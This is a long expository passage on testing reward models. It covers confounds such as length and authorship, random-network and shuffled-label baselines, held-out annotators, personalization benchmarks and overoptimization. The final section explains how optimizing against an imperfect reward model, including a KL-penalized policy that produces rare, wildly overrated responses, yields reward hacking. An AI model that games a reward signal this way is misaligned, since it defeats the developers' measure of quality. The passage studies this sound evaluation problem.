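Authorship is the closest counterpart to the blocks. Suppose a developer builds each pair from one answer by a strong language model and one by a weak model. People usually prefer the strong model's answer, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. Testing on new prompts doesn't prevent this, because the same two models wrote the test answers. Authorship can be easy to learn, as the small classifier in the preference leakage experiments showed.

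Length, formatting and tone can work the same way. Longer answers often contain more information, and careful answers are often polite. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They trained the models first on the text alone and then with four extra inputs: the response's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how similar in meaning it was to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every text-only model scored below 0.74. The extra inputs improved all ten models, and the best reached 0.84.

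These results suggest that the four properties help predict people's choices, but they do not show how much an ordinary reward model relies on them. The gain is a little puzzling, because a model that reads the text could in principle work out its length. Oprea and Bâra found that each property had only a weak effect alone and that combinations mattered more, so a developer who checks one property at a time may miss the combined effects.

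To measure how much a score relies on a property, a researcher has to change the property and keep the content the same. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, does this for length and formatting. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in a short version, a long plain version and a long version with formatting. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the leading reward models of the time picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. This shows that the failure can occur, but those models are two years old, so the result doesn't show how common it is today.

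Wang's five-letter test took the same approach, as did the preference leakage experiment that rewrote answers in a neutral style.

### The salmon and the random network

Another way to check what a score rests on is to run the analysis on data that should contain no effect. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels. They used a threshold of p < 0.001 with no correction for the number of tests, so about eight voxels should pass from noise alone. Sixteen passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

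They then applied two standard corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxels passed with either correction.

Correction can also hide real effects. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe an attention task in which only one region, on the right side of the brain, passed a corrected threshold. The signals below the threshold were much more symmetrical. Taylor and colleagues recommend showing such signals in faded colours instead of leaving them out.

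*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to language models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any "finding" in it must come from the method or the input text. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activity. They trained the same probes on a real network and on 100 copies with random weights, then compared the results.

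| What the probe predicted | Real network against guessing | Real network against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Where a named place is on the map | Much better, even before the first layer | The last layers better |

A random network preserves some information about the words in a review, so a probe can still detect a word like "awful". A probe that does better than guessing therefore shows very little about what the network has learned. For the place names, the researchers randomised the network's layers but kept its learned representations of word meanings, which already contained a good deal of geographic information.

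They calculate the p-value by counting. If *B* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

Li and colleagues had used a similar baseline to test the EEG study's second claim, that brain signals could help a computer classify images. In their preprint, they replaced the brain-derived codes with random numbers that differed by category. The resulting image classifier scored 95.9%, compared with the 89.7% that Spampinato and colleagues had reported using EEG. A high score therefore required codes that separated the categories, but no brain data.

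### A procedure for testing the score

A developer can apply these ideas to a reward model as follows:

1. **Shuffle the labels.** Flip a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as the winner, then rerun everything, including training and the choice of checkpoint. Do this at least 20 times and use the formula above. This check exposes luck and circular selection, as the random-data demonstration of 2009 did. It can't detect a confound, because the coin flips break the link between the label and the confound too.
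2. **Shuffle by group.** For each pair of language models that wrote the responses, flip one coin to decide which model always wins. If a reward model trained on these arbitrary labels scores well on new prompts, it can recognise the authors. This is the counterpart of the arbitrary block labels in the EEG study. It shows that the shortcut is available, not that the original reward model took it.
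3. **Remove the prompt.** Train and test a model that sees only the two responses. If it scores almost as well as the full model, most of the score doesn't depend on whether the response answers the question. Some good qualities are visible without the prompt, however, so a score above 50% isn't a fault in itself.
4. **Predict from length alone.** Always pick the longer response, or fit a simple classifier to length, formatting, refusals and authorship. The result is the score that a model could reach without reading for meaning. A reward model that beats it may still use these properties for part of its score.
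5. **Match the pairs.** Test the model on pairs whose responses have about the same length, then on pairs in which the shorter response won. This removes the advantage of the property that the developer matched on, but not of any other.
6. **Rewrite the responses.** Change the length or tone and keep the content, then have people judge the new pairs, because rewriting can make a response better or worse. This is the strongest of the checks, but also the most laborious.
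7. **Test a random network.** Give the reward model's network random weights, freeze them, and train only the final scoring layer. The gap between this score and the real one shows what the learned network adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar, and a model that passes it may still have learned to prefer polite answers to true ones.

The first check needs the whole pipeline because the baseline is not exactly 50%. With 2,000 shuffled pairs, the best of 20 unrelated models would score about 52% on average. The baseline varies more in small samples. Discover's *Machine Learning* explains this using an experiment in which Combrisson and Jerbi ran three common classifiers on random "brain activity". In the 78% example, luck could not plausibly explain the whole score, so the later checks matter more.

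Suppose the developer applies the fourth and fifth checks and finds that the longer response won in 1,240 of the 2,000 pairs. All figures in the table except the totals are invented for this calculation.

| | Pairs | Model correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | 1,240 | 1,116 | 90.0% |
| Shorter response won | 760 | 444 | 58.4% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 1,560 | 78.0% |

Always picking the longer response would score 62%. The model does better than that, and it is right on 58.4% of the pairs where the shorter response won, so it isn't relying on length alone. But it does much better on the pairs where the longer response won, getting 90.0% of them right. If the two kinds of pair were equally common and the model's accuracy on each stayed the same, its overall accuracy would be the average of the two, 74.2%.

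Length may not explain all of the difference between 90.0% and 58.4%. People may disagree more about pairs in which the shorter response won, which would lower the highest agreement a model could reach on those pairs. The developer should measure how often people agree with each other in both groups before attributing the difference to the model.

### When people prefer the confound

Someone could object that length isn't a confound. An annotator reads the whole response and may like it because it is long, whereas when a person saw a photograph has nothing to do with what was in it. If so, a reward model that ignored length would predict people's choices less well.

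The objection is right if the developer claims only to predict which response people will choose. Matching the pairs on length would remove part of what the model is supposed to predict, and the developer could fairly report the full 78%. The objection fails if the developer claims that the model recognises more accurate or more helpful answers. Length is then at best a clue to accuracy or helpfulness, and it would be misleading when an answer is padded.

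Either way, the developer should compare the size of the preference in people and in the model. Suppose annotators choose a padded version of an answer, with no new information, over the original 55% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded version higher in 85% of the same pairs. People do have the preference, but the model applies it too consistently. Choosing the slightly more popular version is the right prediction for a single pair, but a model that does this over many pairs can treat a weak average preference as a rule and miss the cases in which people want a short answer. Asking several people about each pair would show whether the model scores the shorter answer higher when most people prefer it.

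### Present in the model, used by the model

Successful decoding shows that a set of signals contains information, but not that the brain uses it. The area where researchers can best decode something isn't necessarily the area the brain relies on for it, as Ritchie and colleagues illustrate with the example of motion in the visual cortex.

Probes have the same limit. A researcher might train a probe to tell from a reward model's internal activity whether a response is honest. If the probe works, the activity contains information about honesty, but the final score may not depend on that information. The language model the reward model was built from had probably already learned it from ordinary text, before preference training. Running the same probe on the original language model would show whether preference training added anything.

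To test whether a network uses some information, researchers usually remove it and see whether the output changes, but this test can also fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two parts of a network, *A* and *B*, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that part. Setting *A* to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the output depends on *A*. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes to try.

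A developer who says that a reward model "has learned human values" therefore needs more evidence than an accuracy figure or a successful probe. The developer could start by changing one valued quality at a time. To test honesty, they could write a false version of a response with the same length and tone, and check that its score falls. If the score falls across many subjects, the developer can claim that the scores respond to honesty in responses of those kinds.

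Even then, different sets of values can produce the same choices on the tested pairs. In the pair about the South African president, a model that rewards true statements would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. So would a model that rewards cautious wording, because that answer also told the user to check the latest sources. To tell the two models apart, the developer needs pairs in which the cautious answer is false. Both models would make the same choices on pairs in which the true answer is also the cautious one, even if the developer added thousands of them.

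## Testing on people the model has never seen

A reward model can closely match the judgments of the annotators who labeled its training data and still predict other people's judgments poorly. A test that uses the same annotators can't show how well the model predicts anyone else's judgments. A test can be new in three ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What is new in the test | How to split the data | What a good score supports |
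|---|---|---|
| Only the items | The same annotators label new prompts | The model predicts these annotators' choices |
| The people too | Some annotators from the same pool contribute only to the test | The model predicts the choices of people like these |
| The population | Everyone from one country, age group or profession contributes only to the test | The model works beyond the population it learned from |

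### Recognising the person instead of the condition

Suppose researchers want to detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walk, and each volunteer records dozens of walks on a phone. If the researchers split the recordings at random, nearly every volunteer appears in both the training and the test data. All of a volunteer's recordings carry the same label (Parkinson's or not), so the classifier can score well by recognising each walker and recalling the label, without learning anything about the disease.

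In 2017, Sohrab Saeb and colleagues compared splitting by recording with splitting by person, using real sensor data and a simulation. Splitting by recording often made accuracy on new people look far better than it was. The team also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split by recording.

In 2019, Elias Chaibub Neto and colleagues worked out how to measure the problem. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, and then split the recordings at random as before. The new labels had nothing to do with anyone's health, so a classifier could beat chance only by recognising people. They found that the problem was serious in several real datasets. Their test uses the same logic as the test with arbitrary block labels in the EEG dispute.

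Preference data are a little safer, because the same annotator picks the first response in some pairs and the second in others. A model can't infer the answer just from knowing who the annotator is, but it can learn that annotator's tastes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so a reward model might learn to associate a frequent visitor's favourite subjects or phrasing with that visitor's preference for short answers. This would help it predict the same visitor's later choices, but not those of anyone new.

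### Predictions that fared worse for some groups

*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that predict behaviour from brain scans work equally well for African Americans and white Americans. The data came from 948 adults in the Human Connectome Project and 5,351 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. White Americans were the largest group in both datasets.

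They trained models on people of all backgrounds and tested them on African Americans and white Americans matched for age, sex, head movement and the score to be predicted. They judged the predictions mainly by how much of the variation in a score they explained. Among the adults, predictions were significantly better for white Americans on 42 of 51 measures and for African Americans on none. Among the children, they were better for white Americans on 20 of 36 measures and for African Americans on five.

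Most of these measures were hard to predict for anyone, so many of the comparisons are between two poor predictions. The pattern also appeared in the few measures the models predicted reasonably well. Among adults, predictions were better for White Americans on five of six such measures. Among children, they were better for White Americans on four of nine and for African Americans on one.

In the children's data, the models tended to underestimate African Americans' cognitive scores more than white Americans', and to overestimate problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. The correlation between predicted and actual scores within a group can hide consistent errors like these, because it stays the same if every prediction is lowered by ten points. On several measures, the predictions for African Americans had larger errors but a higher correlation with the actual scores.

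An obvious remedy is to train on more people from the group that the model serves badly. Li and colleagues tried this with the children, keeping the number of training participants the same each time:

| Training participants | Measures predicted better for white Americans | Better for African Americans | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans only | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Half from each group | 24 | 5 | 7 |
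| African Americans only | 19 | 8 | 9 |

Training on African Americans improved the predictions for them but did not close the gap, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. If a reward model serves one group badly, adding annotators from that group may therefore not fix the problem.

People also differ in several ways at once. In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers of autism and other conditions in two datasets, of 297 and 551 people. They combined each person's age, sex and scanning site into one number, the probability that someone with that background had a diagnosis. People with similar numbers have similar backgrounds, so they could use the number to vary how diverse the training and test groups were.

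Diversity among participants substantially affected how well the classifiers predicted new people, even after matching participants and adjusting for age, sex and site. The brain patterns the classifiers relied on also changed with diversity. This may be one reason larger studies tend to report lower accuracy. However, a large dataset can still underrepresent some groups. Only five of the 297 people in the autism dataset were female, so a good score there would be almost no evidence that a classifier works for girls and women.

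### Reading preferences from brain signals

Some researchers want to replace the annotator's click with a brain signal, partly to help people who can't easily speak or type. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten people while each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or not. Their best decoder predicted the judgment with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press.

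This accuracy appears to have been measured on people whose own recordings helped train the decoder. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for people left out of training, and they concede that performance without calibrating to each person "is still limited". They also asked for every rating twice in quick succession and dropped trials in which the answer changed, which probably removed the hardest judgments.

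Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University did test their decoder on new people in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025). They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. The decoder used this signal to classify the play as good or bad or, in a harder version, as one of three levels of quality. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. Apart from the first row, the scores are averages over six tasks.

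| Whose data trained the decoder | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The tested person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that included the tested person | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, then 20% of the tested person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Nobody's (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on new people, and calibration brought them slightly above chance. Santaniello and colleagues describe the improvement on two levels as nearly 17%, but it is about 13% when calculated from the published scores. Both figures are relative gains, and the F1 score itself rose by about 0.06.

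The higher scores may also be inflated. The researchers cut the signal into windows of five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Once an agent began to play badly, it continued until the end of the episode, so neighbouring windows usually shared a label too. The researchers do not say whether they kept overlapping windows on the same side of the split. If they didn't, a decoder could match a test window to a near-copy in the training data, as the EEG classifiers did with blocks of photographs. This could raise the scores in every row of the table that uses the tested person's data, but not in the test on other people.

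In the group's first report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), one decoder's score rose from 0.72 to 0.863 when the researchers kept only three summary statistics of the signal. They did not mention using separate data to choose the statistics, so part of the rise may be a winner's curse. They acknowledged that most of their models performed poorly on new participants, but gave no score for this.

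A follow-up paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used the decoders to help train a simulated robot, which learned faster. Adding noise to the decoders' output reduced the benefit, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain signal was responsible. But they had trained the decoders on all the available participants. If the robot's training used the same recordings, the decoders could have been repeating memorised labels, and noise would have reduced the benefit in that case too.

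Those labels also recorded how well the agent was playing, not what the participant thought of it. The researchers list this as a limitation. Even a decoder that worked on everyone would still need testing against people's own judgments before anyone could call it a preference classifier.

### A claim of robustness across people

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) claim "cross-subject robustness" for a similar system. From recordings of 12 people watching a robot, they decoded the brief EEG response that occurs when someone notices a mistake. They penalized a simulated robot arm when the decoder detected this response.

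Kim and colleagues don't make clear whether they tested their decoders on held-out people. In their methods, they describe training each person's decoder on the other 11 people, but in their experimental set-up, they write that they trained an independent decoder on each person's own data. They give no accuracy for any decoder on a held-out person. The robustness they report is that the robot learned faster with nearly all 12 decoders than without any. They ran this test with the best of five feedback strengths they had already compared. Their method may be useful for training robots, but they haven't shown that their decoders can read a new person's brain signals.

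### What a few examples from a new person can add

Calibration can work when researchers know what to compare. In *Few-Shot Cross-Subject Neural–Image Retrieval via Stimulus-Anchored Latent Bias Calibration*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify from EEG which picture a person was viewing. For each of ten people, they trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that person. They showed the new person a few pictures the others had seen, measured how that person's responses differed from the group's average responses to them, and subtracted part of the average difference from the person's later responses.

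The researchers scored each test as one divided by the rank of the correct picture, then averaged the scores, so a perfect result is 1. In one configuration, the average rose from 0.187 without calibration to 0.201 with two calibration pictures and 0.234 with 16. Calibration did not help consistently across all six configurations they tried. The number of calibration pictures also understates how much data the method needs, because each calibration example averaged four responses, and the researchers used further recordings from the new person to prepare the signals.

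The same design would suit a reward model. A developer could ask each new user to label pairs that many others have already labelled, and measure how the user's choices differ from the usual ones. If every new user labelled different pairs, the developer would find it harder to tell an unusual user from an unusual set of pairs.

### Held-out annotators in text

Text reward models have passed at least one early test on new people. For the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of held-out annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups.

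A loss of 2.8 points is small, but the new people came from a narrow population. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers, and given them all the same instructions. The result is good evidence that a reward model can learn more than the habits of individual annotators, but weak evidence about the much larger and more varied public that uses chatbots.

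### Benchmarks with personal preferences

Several recent benchmarks test whether reward models can adapt to different users, but the "users" are often partly or wholly invented.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,830 real questions, each from a different user. The source dataset also contained the users' earlier questions and a list of points that each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Five annotators and a final checker rated the answers, but nobody asked the users which they preferred, so the preferences are reconstructions.

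The highest accuracy in any of the benchmark's three subject areas was 75.9%. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models perform poorly at personalization, but they gave the model no information about the user. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts a stranger's preferences, which often match most people's. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written both answers in every pair, which may have given it an advantage.

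Adding the user's history directly to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes. Five methods designed for personalization scored between 49% and 68% without the history, but the comparison disadvantages those that learn from several questions per user, because the benchmark has only one. With one question per user, the benchmark also can't measure how accurate a model is for any one user.

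The users in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) are all invented. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality and length. The models then wrote a prompt to suit each response, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to give to teenagers. The best reward model chose the intended response in 70.0% of pairs. When reward models had to pick it out of all four, the best score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because each prompt describes what the user needs, *RMGAP* tests whether a model can follow a stated preference, not whether it can predict an unstated one.

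*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,794 real votes from Chatbot Arena on creative and everyday prompts. The best existing reward model tested matched about 69% of the votes, although it scores 84% on RewardBench 2. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each pair of responses and asked it to propose reasons for preferring either one. A new reward model that received these reasons picked the response they supported 97.3% of the time.

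Real people cast the votes, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons, and nobody checked whether the voters shared them. GPT-4o had seen the responses when it wrote the reasons, so matching the reasons to the responses should be fairly easy. Jia and colleagues held out whole topics and whole types of reason, but not people. The 97.3% result supports their claim that a user can state a criterion and get a ranking that follows it, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a new user's choices.

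| Benchmark | Who the users are | Who decided the better response | Held-out people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | Real people who asked one test question each | A list of points, checked by other people | No users' own choices to predict |
| RMGAP | Invented style profiles | The design of the prompts | No people |
| Subjective leaderboard | Real voters with reasons guessed by GPT-4o | The guessed reasons | No |

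A better test would take several choices from each of many real people, calibrate the model on some of those choices, and use it to predict the rest. PRISM contains repeated ratings from the same annotators, so it could support at least a rough version of this test.

### An average can hide who benefits

Suppose a decoder reaches 70% accuracy in five of 20 people and performs at chance (50%) in the other 15. Its average accuracy is 55%, which will often be significantly above chance on the standard statistical test if there are enough trials per person. A reader might conclude that the decoder works in people generally, although it fails in three quarters of those tested.

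Carsten Allefeld and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that when researchers train and test a separate decoder on each person, its true accuracy can't fall below chance. The average true accuracy is therefore above chance if the decoder works in even one person, so a significant average shows only that some people's brain signals carry the information. They proposed prevalence inference, which estimates the share of the population for whom the decoder works.

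The simplest version uses the person with the lowest score:

1. Let *N* be the number of people tested and *m* the lowest score among them. Let *q* be the probability that guessing would score at least *m* on one person.
2. If the decoder works for a share *g* of the population, the probability that a random person scores at least *m* is no more than g + (1 − g)q.
3. The probability that all *N* people do so is no more than that number to the power *N*.
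4. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *g* gives a lower limit on the share, with 95% confidence:

g = (0.05^(1/N) − q) / (1 − q)

The method also works for a reward model, although one can do worse than guessing for someone with unusual tastes. Suppose that, among the developer's 40 annotators, the lowest agreement with the model was 22 of 50 pairs. Guessing would do at least that well 84% of the time. The formula gives (0.928 − 0.839) / (1 − 0.839), or about 0.55, so the model beats guessing for at least 55% of the population.

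That may be true, but doing better than a coin flip is a very low standard. If "works" meant an accuracy above 70%, a model just below 70% would still almost always get at least 22 of 50 pairs right, so *q* would be close to 1 and the formula would support no conclusion. Developers usually need to know how accuracy varies between people, as well as how many people the model does better than a coin flip for.

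### The 78% example, person by person

The developer's 78% could come from 40 annotators whose choices the model predicts equally well. It could also come from two very different groups (invented figures):

| Annotators | Pairs | Model correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,600 | 1,344 | 84% |
| 8 | 400 | 216 | 54% |
| All 40 | 2,000 | 1,560 | 78% |

For a fifth of the annotators, the model is barely better than guessing, and the announced figure gives no hint of it.

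Fifty pairs are too few to measure the model's accuracy for one person precisely. If the model agrees with an annotator on 27 of 50 pairs, its true accuracy for that person could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%. Even if the true accuracy were 78% for everyone, the measured accuracy would vary by chance, from about 65% for the lowest of the 40 annotators to about 90% for the highest. The developer would need about 260 pairs from one person to measure an accuracy near 78% to within five points.

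The spread across all 40 people is much more informative. The two groups in the table would give the 40 accuracies a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than twice the 5.9 expected from luck. The developer could therefore be confident that the model is much more accurate for some people than for others, even without being sure about any one person.

Finding the group the model serves badly is harder, because it is double dipping to pick the annotators with the lowest model accuracy and then report that same accuracy. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the lowest eight would average about 70%. The developer can avoid this by using 25 of each person's pairs to pick the group and the other 25 to measure the model's accuracy for it. The pairs don't need to be split if the group is defined in advance, such as annotators from one country.

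### A procedure for testing on new people

1. Name the people that the claim covers, and recruit annotators from all the main groups among them. Record relevant background details with the annotators' permission.
2. Set aside whole annotators before training or choosing a model. If there are too few to spare, rotate them in groups, as OpenAI did.
3. Have familiar and held-out annotators label the same new pairs. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may come from the pairs instead of the people.
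4. Report the spread of accuracy between people next to the spread that luck would produce. Give the number of pairs per person, and the number of people as well as pairs behind every interval, because extra labels from the same people add little.
5. Report the worst-served group, choosing the groups before seeing the results. Measure how often people in each group agree with one another, since a group that disagrees a lot has a lower agreement ceiling.
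6. To make a claim about a new population, leave an entire population out of training. A developer with many annotators could also order them by background, as Benkarim and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy falls as the test annotators become less like the training annotators.
7. Test calibration separately. Give the model a fixed number of choices from each new person and score it on that person's other choices. Compare it with the uncalibrated model and with a model calibrated on somebody else's choices. If someone else's choices help just as much, the model has learned about the task and not about the person.

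The calibration test needs its own figures because an overall average can hide a large benefit to a few annotators. If calibration raises accuracy from 54% to 64% for the eight badly served annotators and leaves the other 32 unchanged, the average over all 40 rises by only two points.

### One model for everyone or one for each person

If those eight annotators have stable tastes of their own, a better shared model may not help them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should train models to reflect such differences instead of averaging them. Suppose 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A model trained on their combined labels will learn to be direct with everyone. Someone who is also in the minority on tone, length and technical detail will find it unsuitable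 in several ways.

The main argument for a shared standard is accountability. Auditors can test one model and publish what they find, but they can't inspect a different version for every user. Personalized models could also learn to flatter or manipulate people, or to show them only views they already hold. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks and proposes that style, tone and level of detail could vary freely, while factual accuracy, safety and protection of other people would stay the same for everyone. Sensitive or political subjects would need extra safeguards.

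These limits are sensible but hard to apply. Gârbacea treats a preference for confident answers, or for answers that admit uncertainty, as a legitimate difference between people. But removing a warning that the evidence is weak changes what the answer claims, so it affects accuracy as well as style. A reward model that learns from a user's choices has no obvious way to separate style from accuracy.

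Gârbacea also argues that personalization would help people with minority tastes without making the model worse for anyone else, but this holds only if the model infers each person's tastes correctly, which is far from certain. Raw user histories made the reward models in Personalized RewardBench less accurate. A developer also can't check the result for every user, since few people would label 260 pairs. A developer can realistically show only that the calibration method helps a sample of new people, including those the shared model serves worst. Until a method passes that test, a shared model with a published spread of accuracy is the safer choice.

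## Testing the model in the use it is meant for

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from responses that existed before the reward model scored them. In use, the reward model influences which responses people see. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, or trains a language model to earn higher scores, gets responses that the reward model rates unusually highly. Some of those ratings are accurate, and others are too high because of the model's errors, just as luck explained part of the results for the best-looking voxels and the best of 20 checkpoints. A valid accuracy figure therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is safe to optimise against.

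### How much of the winner's score is real

For best-of-N sampling, the effect is easy to calculate if each score is the response's true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions:

1. Measure everything from the average response, in units of the standard deviation of the true values. If the error has variance σ², the scores have variance 1 + σ².
2. Let *m* be the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For *N* = 16, *m* is 1.77. The winner's score then averages m√(1 + σ²).
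3. True value contributes 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in scores, so responses with a score of *s* have an average true value of s/(1 + σ²). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version of this step.
4. The winner's true value therefore averages m/√(1 + σ²).

If value and error have equal variances, σ² is 1. With 16 candidates, the winner scores 1.77 × √2, or about 2.5, but half of that is error, so its true value is only about 1.25.

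| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The overstatement and the true value both grow with the number of candidates. If errors always followed this pattern, a longer search would improve the responses less than the developer expected, but would never make them worse.

Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²) is the correlation between score and true value. Equal variances (σ² = 1) give an accuracy of 75%. For the 78% example, ρ would be 0.77, and the best of 16 candidates would score about 2.3, of which 1.4 would be real. The real share is probably somewhat larger, because the 78% measures agreement with noisy labels rather than true values.

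### When the errors are less convenient

Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme ones, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. As the number of candidates grows, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate falls back towards the average, until choosing it is no better than choosing at random.

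Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of its responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a model can collect a lot of reward by occasionally producing a wildly overrated response. This barely changes the KL divergence because nearly all the other responses stay the same. Training may not find this strategy, and capping the reward rules it out.

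Errors may also be correlated with value. With equal variances and normal distributions, half of the winner's score is still real whatever the correlation, but a negative correlation shrinks both halves. For selection to favour worse-than-average responses, the errors would have to outweigh the value so strongly that pairwise accuracy fell below 50%, which a developer would notice. It is much harder to notice errors that work against value only among rare responses with high scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt:

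| Response | How often the language model writes it | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different responses at random, the reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because C seldom appears. But whenever C is among the candidates, it wins. The averages for best-of-N sampling follow from the table:

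| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With 16 candidates, most of the improvement has already gone, although the score is still creeping up.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful a reward model is, both for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and 20 language models wrote most of the responses. What counts as the right response depends on the category:

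- For factuality, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate. Some of the wrong responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors.
- For precise instruction following, a program checked whether each response obeyed the rule.
- For maths, the most common answer among many attempts served as the reference, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rules about when to refuse, and the researchers again checked every item.
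- For focus, a language model altered the prompt slightly, so that the wrong responses answered a different question.
- For ties, the researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model recognises responses that meet a standard, and not which of two acceptable responses people like more.

To test best-of-N sampling, the researchers had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the responses it scored highest. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, at least when the goal is correct answers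 and the language model often gets them wrong. With stronger language models, too many of the 16 responses were right for the choice to matter much.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The language model averaged 54.1 before training. The two columns below use different sets of tests, so their results can't be compared.

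| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

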